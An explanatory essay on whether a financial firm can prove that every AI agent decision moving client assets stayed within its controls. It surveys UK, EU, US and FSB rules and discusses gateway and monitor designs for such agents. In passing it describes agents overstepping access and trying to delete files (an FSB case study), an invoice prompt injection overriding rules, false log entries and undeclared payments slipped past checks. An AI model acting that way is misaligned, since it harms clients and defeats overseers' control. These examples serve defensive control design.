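# Can a financial firm show, live and afterwards, that every AI decision stayed within its controls?

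## What the claim says and what would have to be true

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, so an agent with access to a payment system, a trading platform or a digital wallet can move money. Financial firms have long controlled such transfers with limits, approvals and records, but they built most of these controls for transfers chosen by people or by programs with fixed, simple rules. An agent works out for itself how to reach a goal, so nobody can be sure in advance what it will try to send, or where. Clients, auditors and regulators therefore want to know whether the agent stayed within its limits.

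A firm might claim that every automated decision stayed within its controls, and that it can show this. An automated decision is a choice by software to move an asset, change an exposure or decline to do either, without a person approving that particular choice. The firm's statement contains several claims, and it could have good evidence for some of them and none for the rest.

### What agents do with client assets today

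Most AI agents now used in finance never handle a client's money. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) gives detailed UK figures from a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), and the same share used agents to support a person's decisions. About 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used agents for trades, payments or approving customer outcomes, or expected to in the coming year.

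The label "agentic" is also unreliable. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA's board, observed that people increasingly apply it to older rules-based workflows that have little real autonomy. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise some skepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption because the terms have no clear definition.

Large financial institutions are limiting AI's control over money. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Financial Times. In October 2026 JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside agents brought by customers cannot move customers' money. Authorised connections may still read balances. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents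 Move Money* (2026) reports that Schwab was blocking Meta's agent, Muse, dozens of times a week, while JPMorganChase was building its own automatic cash sweep. The banks seem to object mainly to automation that someone else runs.

In May 2026 the Swiss digital asset bank Sygnum (2026) announced that, in a live test, it had used an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude to carry out transactions on a public blockchain. The client typed an instruction in ordinary language. The agent broke it into steps, prepared a transaction for each one, examined the smart contracts involved (programs on the blockchain that hold or exchange assets) and flagged risks. It then presented each transaction to the client, who approved and signed it in a wallet on their own device. The private key, the secret number needed to move assets out of the wallet, stayed on that device throughout. Sygnum lists stablecoin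 transfers, asset swaps and lending positions among the operations the agent can handle.

The test was narrower than the phrase "live transactions" suggests. The money belonged to an individual who already held it in their own custody, and Sygnum used no client data, accounts or funds. Sygnum does not yet offer the agent to clients. The design also contained no automated decisions in the sense given above, because a person approved every step. This protects the wallet because an agent without the key cannot move anything from it, whatever the agent plans. But the protection depends on the person's attention. Mills warns that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to review, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output.

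### The governance perimeter

Once people stop approving each step an AI agent takes, a firm needs another way to control what the agent does with money. A governance perimeter is the boundary inside which a firm's rules, checks and records apply to its automated systems. The term has no settled definition, and people in the industry use it and related terms loosely. In July 2026 Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, and eight financial and payments companies published a white paper called "Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime", or SAFR. Bernama's *Singapore Unveils Safeguards Framework For AI Agents In Finance* refers to SAFR's "governance checkpoints", and Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) refers to "risk boundaries" that firms set for themselves.

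SAFR is not binding, but its design comes close to a governance perimeter in the strict sense. As PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) sets out, it has four components:

- an identity layer, which establishes what the agent is and what it may do
- a store of the rules that apply to that agent
- an engine that tests each proposed action against those rules
- a log of every decision

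The engine is a gateway, a component that checks each proposed action before it takes effect and can refuse it. An action can go ahead, go ahead with a flag for later review, wait for a person's approval, or fail. With the second outcome, the money may be gone by the time anyone reviews a flagged transfer.

The Responsible AI Institute's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* draws the boundary much wider. It extends a firm's "risk perimeter" into suppliers' systems that the firm neither controls nor fully observes, where a supplier can update a model without the firm knowing. Harm can start anywhere in that perimeter, but a claim about controls needs a narrower boundary, because a firm cannot vouch for rules in places where it does not apply them. The gap between the two boundaries is large in practice. 凤凰网 reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that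 firms in the UK survey rated most important, yet only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. A gateway can still test every transfer that a supplier's model proposes, but the firm does not control the model's training or updates.

The regulatory perimeter, by contrast, determines which businesses need a licence. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, an account of the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), that Parliament sets this perimeter in the UK and that a company cannot step outside it by calling itself a technology provider. The FCA also expects firms to understand the controls they need in real time and under stress. A system can be inside one perimeter and outside the other. A fully licensed bank might run a forgotten script that moves client cash with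 its own login and goes through no checks, while an unlicensed software company's model might work entirely behind a licensed firm's gateway.

### An example firm

To test the claim, suppose a UK investment firm has 400 clients and its agents make 50,000 transfers a day on the clients' behalf. Each transfer, or asset movement, moves money, securities or digital assets between accounts or owners. The firm has five controls.

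- C1: the destination is on the client's approved list.
- C2: no transfer exceeds £1m.
- C3: no client's exposure to one counterparty exceeds £5m.
- C4: client assets never meet the firm's own debts.
- C5: each transfer suits the client's mandate, the agreement that says what the firm may do with the client's money and to what end.

A control is a rule together with the means of applying it, so a rule in a policy manual is only part of a control. The UK survey suggests that many firms lack the means of applying their rules. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about as many reported periodic reviews of their systems.

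C3 concerns client exposure, which is what a client could lose to a given counterparty, market or product at a given moment. A counterparty is the other party to an arrangement, such as a bank that holds the client's deposit or a company whose bonds the client owns. Exposure can change without any transfer. If a client holds £4.8m of one company's bonds and their price rises by 5%, the exposure becomes £5.04m and C3 fails. If an agent then checks the account and leaves the bonds alone, that is also an automated decision, and the client stays over the limit as a result.

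Sygnum's arrangement would not work for a firm of this size. Reviewing each of the day's 50,000 transfers for one minute would take 833 hours, or more than a hundred people working eight-hour shifts. The firm has to let software approve most transfers, which moves its staff from being what Mills calls "approvers", who authorise the key steps, to "observers", who set boundaries in advance and watch the outcomes. Mills expects this to make accountability and auditability harder, because no person has made the individual decision.

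### Five premises

The first half of the firm's claim has an exact form. Let *D* be the set of all automated decisions the firm's agents made in a day. For a decision *d* in *D*, let *F* be the facts as they stood when the agent made it: balances, prices, approved lists, mandates. The claim is then that

*Ci(d, F)* = pass, for every *d* in *D* and every *i* from 1 to 5.

The transfers alone produce 250,000 of these results a day, and one failure makes the claim false. A firm that kept 99.99% of its transfers within every control would still have five transfers a day in breach. The claim could also be true even if the controls were poor. If a fraudster persuades a client to add the fraudster's account to the approved list, a payment to that account satisfies C1.

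For the whole claim to hold, including the part about showing it, five things would have to be true.

1. Every decision passes through the perimeter. Coverage is the share of consequential actions that actually pass the gateway and reach the record, and the word "every" requires it to be 100%. If agents sent 40 of the day's transfers through a bank login that bypasses the gateway, all the gateway's results could be correct and the claim still false.
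2. The firm can decide each control from facts then available. C2 compares two numbers. C5 is a judgement control, one whose test needs an assessment, and two competent people might read the same mandate and disagree about the same transfer.
3. The check works in time, and nobody can skip it. Real-time monitoring includes checks before an action takes effect and checks within seconds afterwards, but only the first kind can prevent a breach.
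4. The record is complete, true and unaltered. A tamper-evident log, built so that later changes or deletions can be detected, helps with the last of these. It does nothing for an entry that was false from the start. For that the firm needs reconciliation, in which someone compares two independently kept records of the same events, such as the firm's log and the bank's statement, and explains every difference.
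5. An independent person can confirm the result from that record. This is the work of a retrospective audit, which tests past actions against the controls and which someone other than the system's operators carries out. Auditors normally aim for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, and that already sits uneasily with "every".

A firm that makes a weaker claim can do without some of these premises. If it promises only to show afterwards that no breach occurred, it could drop the third, because a complete and true record would let an auditor confirm that all 50,000 transfers complied even if nothing would have stopped a bad one. A firm that cares only about preventing breaches could drop the fourth and fifth, though it would have little evidence to offer a client who asked for it. Both firms still need the first two, because nobody can check a decision, live or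 later, if no check or record captured it or if there is no way to decide whether it met the control.

### Being within controls, knowing it and proving it

The claim does not distinguish between staying within controls, knowing that this happened, and correctly saying so. At the example firm, the gateway fails for ten minutes one afternoon and lets everything through unchecked. If the agents work evenly around the clock, about 350 transfers go out in that time. All of them happen to comply, so the firm stays within its controls but does not know it. A manager who said that evening that the firm had stayed within its controls would be right by luck.

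The next morning an employee goes through the 350 transfers on the bank's statement one by one. He checks destinations against the approved lists and amounts against the limit, rebuilds each client's exposures, confirms that no payment settled one of the firm's own debts, and reads the mandates. Every transfer passes, so the firm now knows that it stayed within its controls, leaving aside any doubtful cases under C5.

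Six months later an auditor asks about the outage. The firm's system keeps no earlier versions of the approved lists when clients change them, and the employee noted only "all OK". The firm still knows what he found, in the ordinary sense that a careful colleague reported it. But it cannot prove it to the auditor, who cannot repeat the test for C1 and has no reason to take the firm's word. Mills describes a similar difficulty with AI models: a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another, and a sound decision will not help if the firm cannot reconstruct its basis.

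A record can also persuade an outsider of something false. Suppose an agent writes its own log entries and records a transfer of £900,000 when the bank moved £1.9m, and nobody alters the entry afterwards. An auditor who checks only the log will find that C2 held, however many times she repeats the test. She could quickly find the breach by checking the bank's statement.

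## What regulators and auditors ask a firm to show

The main rules in the UK, the EU and the US require a firm to build a sensible system of control, test it and keep records. Some also require the firm to check or record every order, but none requires it to prove that every automated decision met every control.

A single breach is still unlawful. If the example firm pays one of its own bills with a client's money, it breaks the UK's client asset rules, even if the other 49,999 transfers that day were correct. The firm has to get every transfer right, but most of the evidence it must give its regulator is about its systems.

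### Automated trading

In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. It covers brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. The broker must maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of this access. These controls must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or the broker, and orders whose price or size is plainly a mistake. The broker must also keep direct and exclusive control over the checks, so that customers cannot bypass them.

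At least once a year, the broker reviews how well the controls work, and its chief executive certifies that they comply with the rule. Every order has to go through the checks, but the certificate covers the system of controls rather than each order. If a software fault let one oversized order through, a broker that had tested the software carefully might still be able to defend the design as reasonable, but it could not truthfully claim that every order had stayed within the limit.

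The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, a set of technical standards that has applied since January 2018. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. A firm that trades by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders before they reach the market. It must monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the triggering event, and have a "kill" function that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. It must also reconcile its trading logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses. Once a year, the firm must assess itself against the standards. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) audit the report, and senior management approves it.

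RTS 6 also allows a firm, in exceptional circumstances, to send an order that its own limits have blocked, if the risk managers verify the override and a designated person authorises it. Suppose the example firm has a looser procedure for C2, under which a manager can lift the £1m limit for an afternoon. If a manager does so and an agent then sends £1.4m, whether that transfer stayed within controls depends on whether C2 means "never more than £1m" or "never more than £1m unless a manager lifts the limit". The firm should decide which meaning applies before it makes any claim, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the one under which it passes.

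EU and UK law also require investment firms to keep data on all their orders and transactions in financial instruments for five years. This duty doesn't cover some automated decisions. If an agent looks at a client's overexposed account and does nothing, there is no order for the firm to record. The trading rules also don't cover plain cash transfers, because no order reaches a market when an agent sends £600,000 from one of a client's bank accounts to another.

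### Client assets

The FCA's Client Assets Sourcebook (CASS) applies to UK firms that hold clients' money or securities, and it covers much of C4. The firm's records must let it distinguish, at any time and without delay, each client's assets from other clients' and from its own. It reconciles its internal records of client money every business day and regularly compares them with the bank's. If the daily check finds a shortfall, the firm must cover it by the end of that day.

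Each year an independent auditor gives the FCA an opinion on whether the firm's systems were adequate throughout the year to let it comply, and on whether it complied on the last day of the year. The auditor also reports the breaches that she or the firm found during the year, however small.

Suppose that on 12 March an AI agent uses £300,000 of client money to pay the example firm's tax bill. The next morning's reconciliation reveals the shortfall, and the firm replaces the money. The auditor lists the breach in her report for the year to 31 December. She may still conclude that the firm's systems were adequate, because they caught the error within a day, and that the firm complied on 31 December. But the firm's claim that every AI decision stayed within its controls has been false since the payment on 12 March.

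Of these regimes, CASS comes closest to providing the evidence the claim would need, because an outside auditor tests the firm against records that other people keep. But the auditor can list only the breaches that somebody noticed. The auditor's report also does not cover the firm's own limits, such as C2 and C3, which the firm could breach all year without breaking a client asset rule.

### How confident an auditor has to be

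The main international standard for audits of this kind, ISAE 3000, defines two levels of confidence. Reasonable assurance lets the auditor state a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the firm maintained adequate systems". For limited assurance, she does less work and concludes only that nothing came to her attention to suggest otherwise. UK rules require a reasonable assurance report for a firm that holds client assets, but only limited assurance for one that has permission to hold them and says it holds none.

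Two audit reports can give the same level of confidence about very different things. Firms that provide services to other financial firms often commission a report on their controls under ISAE 3402 or its American counterpart, SOC 1. In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually six to twelve months.

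A Type 2 report on the gateway would probably be the best independent evidence that the example firm could buy today. The auditor would test a sample of transfers and describe any failures, but could still give a clean opinion if the failures were too few or too minor to stop the controls from achieving their purpose. A clean opinion would give clients good reason to trust the gateway, but it would not guarantee that the controls worked on any particular transfer.

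The auditor also needs criteria precise enough to test against. C2 already provides them. For C5, the firm would first have to write down what makes a transfer suit a mandate, in enough detail for two auditors to reach the same answer.

### What regulators have added for AI agents

The FCA has declined to write separate rules for AI, and its page on agents, published on 24 November 2026, applies existing duties to them. Firms must show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks these create, and which controls they need "in real time and in stress situations", as Albu sets out. The example firm could probably meet this expectation with design documents, test results and a manager who can explain what happens when the gateway fails, but none of that evidence would include a result for any particular transfer.

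Responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers, even when a supplier built the agent. For senior managers too, the legal test in the UK is whether they took reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm to retail customers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) lists monitoring customers' outcomes and putting problems right among these existing requirements. A firm can do much of that monitoring with figures for whole groups of customers.

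The FCA goes into more detail about a customer's consent. According to Business Quarter, a firm has to establish how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have given an agent. The FCA's consumer guidance describes two options, approving each transaction or letting the agent work within preset limits. With the second option, the firm's evidence for a transfer would have to include the limits that applied when the agent made it.

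Customers may also use their own AI agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the regulator's concern that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". Albu adds that a firm should work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents, and what it could owe if it does.

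A month earlier, on 19 October, the FCA had published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), drawn from its supervision of firms, its contacts with the industry and its AI testing programmes. The examples concentrate on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to "be ready to evidence how they meet the FCA's expectations". *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) highlights the risk of relying too heavily on suppliers. At the end of November, the FCA also said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon,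 2026).

Lawyers expect the FCA to supervise firms more strictly. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, reads the Mills review as a sign that supervisors will increasingly ask whether a firm can demonstrate control in practice, whereas good results before launch might once have been enough. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* predict enforcement over failings that the regulator has detected at more than 200 firms. Law firms sell advice on this, so their predictions deserve some caution. But even the stricter supervision that Freshfields expects would focus on whether systems remain reliable and well controlled.

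#### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and cannot bind firms. In June 2026 it consulted on twelve practices for adopting AI, in areas such as governance, data, testing and suppliers. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls them a "menu" and expects more of large firms, and of firms that use AI in critical functions, than of small ones. Following the practices does not excuse a firm from local law. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the practices will still influence supervisors, and recommends that firms keep a central inventory of their AI systems.

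The FSB's final version, published on 15 October, kept the twelve practices but added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026). The FSB now wants firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. It also replaced a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" with a warning, quoted in Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". That weakens the case for supervising an agent like a new member of staff, by explaining the rules and checking now and then. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one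 agent tried to delete data files.

Two other additions are more directly relevant to evidence. The FSB recommends giving every agent a unique identifier and only the powers and access its task needs, which it calls "least agency", according to 葉 (2026), in *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*, a Taiwanese news report that draws on Skadden's analysis. If the example firm's agents shared a login with its staff, nobody could tell from the bank's records whether a person or an agent had sent a given transfer. With separate identifiers, the firm can at least list the transfers its claim covers.

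In DIGIT's summary, the practice on risk management refers to "appropriate documentation, assessments and records of AI use". A firm could arguably satisfy that by keeping an inventory of its systems, without logging what each agent did. The FSB's case studies also tend to report overall results. 葉 describes a multinational bank whose agent system monitors more than 80 million transaction signals a day, and whose fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year. The drop is evidence that the system does some good, but a bank could report the same drop even if its agents broke an internal limit every day.

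Banks and their trade bodies responded favourably. GFMA (2026), a letter from the Global Financial Markets Association, welcomed the consultation, and GRIP's *Industry bodies broadly approve of FSB responsible AI adoption proposals* reports that the American Bankers Association and the Institute of International Finance support the decision not to prescribe rules. There is a reasonable case for that decision, because agents are changing quickly and a detailed rule written around one design could soon become unsuitable. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds the practices clear but thinks they lack "enforceability and specificity". Better Markets has the stronger argument on evidence. Without specific requirements, each firm writes its own criteria, so two firms could both truthfully say that their agents stayed within controls even if one had hardly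 any controls.

#### US guidance and the EU AI Act

US regulators have also set few binding requirements specifically for AI agents. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report (published in December 2025) that agents might act without a person's approval or beyond the authority their user intended, and that their many-step reasoning could make actions hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider tracking agents' actions and decisions, restricting what agents can do, and choosing where a person must step in. The report creates no new duties. The binding rule on supervision, FINRA Rule 3110, again requires a system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance.

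In April 2026, the Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2 to replace its 2011 letter on model risk. The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate and monitor their models in proportion to the risk, but SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore gives banks no test for an agent that runs on a large language model.

The EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that they record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the provider and the business using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for people's life and health insurance. The list does not include moving money or trading securities, so the logging duty would probably not apply to the example firm's transfer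 agents even if the firm served EU clients.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses on this list.

### When someone disputes one decision

Payments law comes closest to imposing a legal duty of proof about individual decisions. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, when a customer denies having authorised a payment, the provider has to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and entered it in its accounts, and that no technical fault affected it. The duty falls on payment providers, so it might fall mainly on the example firm's bank, and it arises only when a customer complains.

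A provider can't know in advance which payments customers will dispute, so to be safe it needs good evidence about all of them, even though it may have to produce that evidence for only a few. For a firm with 50,000 transfers a day, being able to reconstruct any one of them is nearly as demanding as having proof for every one, but the firm can leave most of the checking until somebody asks.

Some respondents to the FSB wanted more attention to this kind of evidence. Andrew J. Devin, who replied as an individual, argued that existing regimes do not specify what evidence would let someone verify, reconstruct and defend a particular decision that relied on AI. JPMorganChase's response lists practices it has identified for governing agents, including tracing each action to the agent responsible, enforcing controls while the agent runs, and keeping circuit breakers and human overrides. A bank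 that did all this would have most of what it needs to produce the proof Devin describes. However, the list describes what the bank considers good governance and does not show how well the controls work.

### The claim beside the rules

The table compares the example firm's claim with each text. The last column gives the part of each duty that comes closest to covering "every decision".

| Text | Force | What a firm must do or show | How close it comes to "every decision" |
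|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15c3-5 | Binding on US brokers with market access | Reasonably designed controls, a yearly review and a chief executive's certificate | Every order must pass the checks; the certificate covers the system |
| RTS 6 and its UK version | Binding on firms that trade by algorithm | Limits before trading, alerts within five seconds, a kill function and a yearly self-assessment | The firm monitors all its algorithmic trading; the assessment covers the system |
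| UK client asset rules | Binding on firms that hold client assets | Accurate records, reconciliations and a yearly auditor's report | An opinion on compliance for one day, plus a list of known breaches |
| UK payments law | Binding on payment providers | Proof that a disputed payment was genuine and correctly recorded | One payment at a time, after a dispute |
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Logs of events, without proof that each one complied; transfers are not on the list |
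| FCA page on agents | Existing duties applied to agents | Understanding of autonomy, risks and controls | No test for individual decisions |
| FSB practices | Voluntary | Governance, documentation, testing and oversight in proportion to risk | No test for individual decisions |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Guidance | Consider tracking and restricting agents | Suggests tracking actions and decisions |
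| SR 26-2 | Guidance | Validate and monitor models | Leaves agents out of scope |
| The example firm's claim | The firm's own choice | A pass on all five controls for every decision | All of them, including decisions to do nothing |

A firm gains little with its regulator by claiming that every AI decision stayed within its controls, and it takes on a new risk. UK firms must communicate with clients in a way that is fair, clear and not misleading, so making this claim to clients can itself become a breach if one decision turns out badly or the firm never had the evidence. In the US, the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 in March 2024 for false and misleading statements about their use of AI.

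## Does every decision pass through the perimeter?

A firm that makes the claim anyway has to know how many decisions its agents made and how many went through the gateway. Both numbers depend on what counts as one decision.

### What counts as one decision

Suppose the example firm's agents review each of the 400 clients' accounts every ten minutes, which comes to 57,600 reviews a day. In 10,000 of these reviews, the agent decides to act and makes an average of five transfers, which accounts for the day's 50,000 transfers. The other 47,600 reviews end without a transfer. Each review takes about 30 steps, such as reading a balance, looking up a price or drafting an instruction.

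If a decision means a transfer, the agents made 50,000 decisions. If it also includes leaving an account alone, they made 97,600, and if it means any step, they made more than 1.7 million. A gateway that checks only transfers, but checks all of them, therefore covers 100%, 51% or 3% of decisions, depending on the definition. A client who hears "every decision" can't tell which definition the firm is using.

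The claim also covers decisions to leave an account alone, so the count should be 97,600. Most of the smaller steps, such as reading a price, can be left out of the count because they put nobody's money at risk. But some steps matter even though they move no money, such as adding an account to a client's approved list. The FSB has warned that an agent "can take hundreds of intermediate steps" and make errors in any of them. 11/11 AI, a company that develops controls for agents, quotes this passage in its submission *Execution Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Infrastructure* (2026). The firm should send all transfers through the gateway, along with any step that changes the facts a control depends on.

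Whether a control passes can also depend on what the firm counts as one decision. An agent that needs to move £1.8m can send two transfers of £900,000. Each transfer satisfies C2, but the plan would fail if the firm treated it as one decision. Software may check units smaller than a single action. In the method described in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), fetching a web page can produce several events, and the monitor checks each one separately.

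Delegation can make mistakes hard to trace. One agent might decide that a client holds too much cash, a second might choose a bond, and a third might send the payment. Counting only the final instruction avoids counting one transfer three times, but the log entry will then show only the agent that sent the payment. If the first agent misread the client's mandate, nobody could trace the mistake to it from that entry. Each instruction should therefore include the identifiers of all the agents that contributed to it.

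Decisions to do nothing are the hardest to count. If the agents reviewed accounts every minute, the number of these decisions would rise more than tenfold without any change in what the clients own. The number is definite only if the firm sets a review schedule and requires a result from every review.

### The reference monitor

Computer security engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) considered computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might write a program to get at secret files. He recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. Each time a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do.

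Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. A gateway for AI agents does the same job, but protects clients' assets instead of secret files.

Anderson meant "always" strictly, arguing that any programs allowed to skip the check become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and testable. If the example firm let an overnight script skip the gateway because the checks slowed it down, the firm would have to protect and test that script as thoroughly as the gateway.

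Anderson's example was the HIS 635, a computer that ran the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that check switched off. The operating system could not be relied on as the check itself, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

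He also explained why attempted break-ins are weak evidence of security. They can reveal flaws, but a failed attempt shows only that the team did not find one. If the example firm hires testers to send money bypassing the gateway and they fail, there may still be a way to do it.

Several recent designs for controlling AI agents build on Anderson's idea, and some include mathematical proofs. *Alignment Contracts* proves that its monitor enforces the rules whatever the language model does, but the proof assumes that the monitor intercepts every relevant effect. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) calls complete checking and the absence of other routes "deployment assumptions". In *Stop Means Stop* (2026), too, the firm's software and network setup brings every action to the gate. An auditor testing coverage would therefore learn more from the firm's network settings and its agreements with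 banks than from the gateway's code.

A route around the gateway can also make the gateway's own checks unreliable. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes messages from a mailbox while an approved tool is reading it. At the example firm, the gateway might approve a £3m deposit because the log shows that the client's exposure to that bank is £1.5m. If another agent has just deposited £1m there through a forgotten login, the £3m deposit will bring the exposure to £5.5m and C3 will fail, even though the gateway applied the rule correctly to the figures it had.

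### Where the gateway can stand

The example firm could put its check in four places.

| Place | What the check has to work with | What can go round it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | Everything the model reads, including the client's request | Text that leads the model to ignore the rule |
| The tool interface | The actions that the agent declares | Code that contacts a bank directly |
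| The payment system | The amount, accounts and time of each payment | Payments through another bank or network |
| The signing key | The exact transaction to be signed | A copy of the key, or a permission signed earlier |

A rule in the model's instructions, such as "never send more than £1m", is easy to add and probably prevents many mistakes, but the model may not follow it, so the firm can't rely on it as a gateway. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted data it should control. A hidden instruction in an invoice could override the rule, however carefully the firm had worded it.

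A check at the tool interface is separate from the model, so text in an invoice can't override its rules. However, *Kairos* (2026) points out that such a check covers only the actions an agent declares. Suppose an agent has a tool for running code and declares that it will run a monthly report. If the code also contains a call to the bank to make a payment, the payment goes out unchecked. *Stop Means Stop* includes a program that searches for such calls, but it misses calls that the software assembles while running and calls inside other companies' code.

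The firm can close much of this gap by moving the check outward. *Kairos* isolates the agent and puts the monitor on the only channel between it and the rest of the world, and *Stop Means Stop* does something similar with network settings that let tools connect only to the gate. The agent then can't reach the bank without passing the check, whatever it declares. But less context is available there. *Kairos* acknowledges that whether an action is authorised often depends on where information came from, which the monitor can only estimate, and on intentions that nobody can fully specify in advance.

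The same trade-off applies at the payment system. A check there covers every payment sent through it, including those from agents the firm has forgotten about, but a payment message usually doesn't include the client's mandate. The example firm could test C2 there quite easily but could hardly test C5. It may need one check near the agent to judge suitability and another at the payment system to make sure no payment goes unchecked.

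### Sole control of credentials

A firm can make its strongest case that every decision passes through the perimeter by controlling the credentials (passwords, keys and certificates) that a bank or blockchain accepts as authority to move assets. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design in which only one component, the broker, holds these credentials. The agents have none, and the protected systems reject any credentials but the broker's. If an agent finds another route to the bank, the bank will refuse its instruction.

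Sole control makes the claim much easier to test, because the firm has to show only that the bank accepts instructions from the gateway and nowhere else. The bank can supply a list of every login, key and signatory with power over the clients' accounts, and an auditor can read it in an afternoon. Without sole control, the firm has to show that none of its programs contains a way round the gateway, and it can never be sure that it has looked everywhere.

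The gateway must also grant only the authority it has checked. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes a temporary authorisation tied to the exact action. For example, the gateway might authorise one payment of £40,000 from client 17 to a named account within the next minute. The agent can't use this permission for a larger sum or a different destination. An hour-long general login would give much weaker protection, because the agent could use it to make any number of other payments.

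Some gaps remain even then. Somebody may have kept a backup copy of the key. A client may have signed a direct debit, which lets another company collect money without a new instruction each time. On some blockchains, an owner can permit a smart contract to move tokens later. The firm also needs a list of these standing permissions. The custodian, which holds the clients' assets, can also make entries under its own powers, for instance to charge a fee.

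Firms may be reluctant to let the gateway hold the only credentials, because if it fails, nobody can move a client's money until it recovers. Most firms would want an emergency login. Anderson's rule about suspended checks applies to that login, so the firm should lock it away, alert several people whenever anyone uses it, and compare every payment made with it against the bank's records.

### Agents that the firm does not run or know about

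If a firm compiles an inventory of its agents by asking each team what it uses, the list will include only the agents that somebody remembered to declare. For example, an analyst may have built an agent to move spare cash between accounts, given it his own login and then changed jobs. Unique identifiers don't help, because nobody issued one to this agent, and the bank's records show its payments under the analyst's name.

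A more reliable method is to start from the bank's list of credentials and find out who or what uses each one. Payments at three in the morning, or twenty in a minute, would suggest that a program is using a person's login. This method can still miss an agent that influences transfers without sending them, such as one that edits the approved lists, so the firm should trace access to those lists in the same way.

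Whether the example firm's gateway covers a supplier's agent depends on who has authority over the clients' accounts. If the agent can only propose transfers, the gateway still controls whether they happen. If the supplier has its own authority over the accounts, transfers may bypass the gateway, and the firm may receive only a report afterwards.

If a client's own agent asks the firm to withdraw £200,000, the decision to withdraw is the client's, but the firm's software decides whether to accept the request and carry it out. That second decision is automated and should be counted. If the agent can instead instruct the custodian directly, the transfer will appear on the custodian's ledger without any decision by the firm.

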